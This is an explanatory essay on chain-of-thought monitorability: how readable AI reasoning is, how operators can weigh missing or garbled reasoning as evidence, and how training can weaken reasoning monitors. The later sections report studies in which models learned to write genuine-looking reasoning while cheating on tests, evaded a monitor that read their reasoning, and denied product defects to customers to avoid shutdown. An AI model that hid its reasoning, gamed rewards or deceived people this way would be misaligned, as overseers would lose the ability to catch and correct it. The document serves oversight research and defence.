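In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, by rewarding short reasoning that still led to correct answers. An AI judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). On a set of science questions, the reasoning shrank from about 71 sentences to 24, while the combined score fell only from 3.79 to 3.48. Reasoning can evidently become much shorter and remain nearly as easy to follow,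 so length alone is a poor reason for suspicion.

### When the model doesn't need to write

Missing reasoning has an innocent cause that is becoming more common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests, models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

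In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how much a model can do without writing and how well it can control what it writes, two abilities that make its reasoning less useful to an overseer. The first ability improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The second could improve with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

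The first stage of training mainly aims to lower a model's perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, developers will keep producing models with less need to show their working, even if no developer wants to hide anything.

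One of the architectural changes is looping, where a model runs the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two small models on eight tasks. Changes in how well a monitor could use the reasoning weren't significantly related to changes in the reasoning's length or the models' success rates. An operator therefore can't rely on either measure to detect when a new design has made the reasoning less informative.

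Missing reasoning is weaker evidence of misbehaviour when innocent agents also omit their reasoning often. Suppose misbehaving agents omit it in 40% of actions and innocent agents in 2%, which gives missing reasoning a likelihood ratio of 20. If innocent agents running on new models omit it in 20% of actions, the ratio falls to 2, and at 40% missing reasoning is not evidence either way. An operator who measured the ratio on an older model should therefore measure it again on the new one.

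### What one unreadable transcript is worth

In the running example, suppose 5% of innocent actions and 10% of misbehaving ones come with unreadable reasoning. The ratio is 2, so unreadable reasoning raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Each day, about 5,000 innocent actions and one misbehaving action would have unreadable reasoning. If the action itself also got an ambiguous verdict, which has a ratio of 15, the combined ratio would be at most 30, giving a probability of about 0.3%.

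Garbled reasoning would be stronger evidence of misbehaviour if models could easily garble it on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were bad at controlling their reasoning text, and that further training after the first stage tended to reduce their control. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, which makes OpenAI's result less reassuring. Deliberate garbling probably still explains few garbled transcripts, but operators shouldn't assume that it will stay rare.

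When a model's reasoning is unreadable or missing in a single case, it is sensible to judge the action on its own and take whatever precautions its possible damage justifies. The operator can also have the model try again, on a different server if possible, before the action runs. If the second attempt is readable and proposes the same action, the garbling was probably a technical fault. If every attempt at one kind of task is unreadable, the operator should investigate the model.

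### Comparing sensitive tasks with matched harmless ones

A model whose reasoning is hard to read everywhere may just have been trained for brevity. It is more worrying if the reasoning is clear on harmless tasks and unclear on sensitive ones that are otherwise the same. For example, an agent could delete old build logs in one task and old security logs in the other, with the same number of files, the same commands and equally precise instructions. The comparison would work like this:

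1. The operator writes a few hundred such pairs, matched for difficulty, length, language and tools.
2. The model does all the tasks on the same servers, in random order.
3. Judges score the reasoning for legibility and coverage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes these measures as an early warning.
4. The operator counts the pairs in which only one of the two transcripts is unreadable.

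Suppose that in 200 pairs of transcripts, each with one from a sensitive task and one from a harmless task, only the sensitive transcript is unreadable in 20 pairs, only the harmless one in four, and both in four. Then 12% of the sensitive transcripts are unreadable, compared with 4% of the harmless ones. If sensitivity made no difference, either transcript would be equally likely to be the unreadable one in the 24 pairs with only one, and the chance of it being the sensitive one in 20 or more of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. No single transcript could provide evidence that strong, because each could be unreadable for an innocent reason that affects both kinds of task equally.

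The judge could still be the cause of the lower scores on sensitive tasks. Jose received feedback that the AI judge in the R1 study marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow, and a judge might find security work harder to follow than housekeeping. Running other models on the same pairs would help rule this out. If their scores drop by as much on the sensitive tasks, the cause is the tasks or the judge. The comparison should also exclude refusals, since a model that declines a task has little to reason about.

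A difference that survives these checks would show that the model's reasoning becomes less readable when the subject is sensitive, but not why. The model might have learned to conceal bad plans, or its developer might have trained it to keep offensive or dangerous material out of its reasoning. Either way, an operator who relies on reading the reasoning has the weakest safeguard where it matters most, but only the first explanation suggests that the model is misbehaving.

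Finding no difference would be less informative than it sounds, because a model can write reasoning that is clear but false. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour. The legibility and coverage scores aren't designed to detect text written to mislead. The operator should therefore also plant misbehaviour in some of the sensitive tasks and see whether a monitor that reads the reasoning catches it.

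### Restricting a model whose reasoning is hard to read

If a model's reasoning is hard to read across many tasks, that can justify restricting the model without any finding of misbehaviour. For example, if the operator relied on reading the reasoning to catch bad payments and can no longer do so, the model should have less access to payments until another safeguard is in place. Winter (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole field in *Suspicious Minds*, saying that advances in capability can't come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise AI.

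How tightly to restrict a model depends on what it can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which discusses structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, accepts unwritten reasoning on tasks that aren't dangerous. An operator can apply this by testing whether the model can still complete the dangerous tasks with written reasoning switched off. If it can't, unwritten arithmetic or file-sorting is no reason for concern. If it can, even perfectly readable reasoning is weak assurance, because the model could do the harmful part without writing it down.

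How much unreadable reasoning matters also depends on how much the reasoning helps the monitor. A monitor that catches 60% of misbehaviour from actions alone and 62% with the reasoning loses little when the text is unreadable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish this difference, which they call uplift, along with measures of whether the reasoning is readable, whether it matches what the model computed, and how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning and details of the architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of this, but none has published all of it.

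Disclosing that a model is hard to monitor may not change much by itself. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and released it anyway. According to the system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Customers can still use such a disclosure to decide which permissions to give the model.

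### Penalising bad-looking reasoning in training

During training, a developer might instead penalise reasoning that looks suspicious or unclear. Baker and colleagues (2025) warned that a model trained to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning may keep misbehaving and become harder to catch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reaffirmed in March 2026 that it would not directly train the reasoning of its leading models to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style.

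Later experiments support the warning. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small model worked on hard mathematics problems in an environment deliberately designed to give any negative number the same reward as the right answer. A second model checked the first model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and the first model was also rewarded for passing this check. It learned to write working that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer.

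*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports how much this can weaken a monitor. The researchers trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. They picked a version that often cheated and hid its cheating, then tried to fix the model with further training. They used hidden tests to identify which programs cheated.

| Model | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Programs that cheat | Cheats flagged | Other programs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
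|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the monitor | 53 | 86% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Then rewarded for length | 233 | 64% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| Then rewarded for informative reasoning | 237 | 27% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

After a model was trained against the monitor, a flag was slight evidence that the program was honest. The researchers chose a version that concealed its cheating well, so the first row shows a possible result of such training, not necessarily a typical one. Rewarding length made the reasoning more than four times as long but barely more useful, so an operator who only demands fuller explanations may get longer ones that help little more.

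The repair in the last row rewarded reasoning for how well it predicted the model's own output. For each attempt at a task, the reward was in essence

log P(output | task, this reasoning) − log [average of P(output | task, reasoning) over all attempts at the task]

If a program has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that came before it, and an average probability of 0.2 given the reasoning from all the attempts, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A promise to solve the problem carefully would fit every program equally and get a reward of zero. The method also penalised the model for changing which outputs followed from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code. Nobody told the model which reasoning looked suspicious, so it had no particular monitor to learn to fool. Undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because the model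 cheated less.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays honest. In another test from the same study, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and then described a monitor that would shut it down for revealing the concealment in its reasoning. The training included no examples of disguised reasoning and no penalty for open reasoning. The model still denied defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught only 40% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects in 25% of the conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

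There is also a case for shaping reasoning directly, which Korbak and colleagues think might make models reason more safely. They say nobody knows how much of this pressure a model can take before its reasoning stops being useful to a monitor. The repair method is promising, but its developers haven't established whether the gains last through further training or hold up against a model that actively tries to evade the monitor. The method also can't reveal reasoning that a model no longer needs to write.

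For now, developers should keep suspicion and readability scores out of the training reward, and test any repair with a monitor that wasn't used to make it. Operators can still use the scores to decide what a model may do. But if developers respond to a restriction by training the model until its scores improve, the restriction becomes an indirect training penalty. Operators should therefore restore permissions after a better score only if the monitor has also caught planted misbehaviour that the developer hadn't seen.
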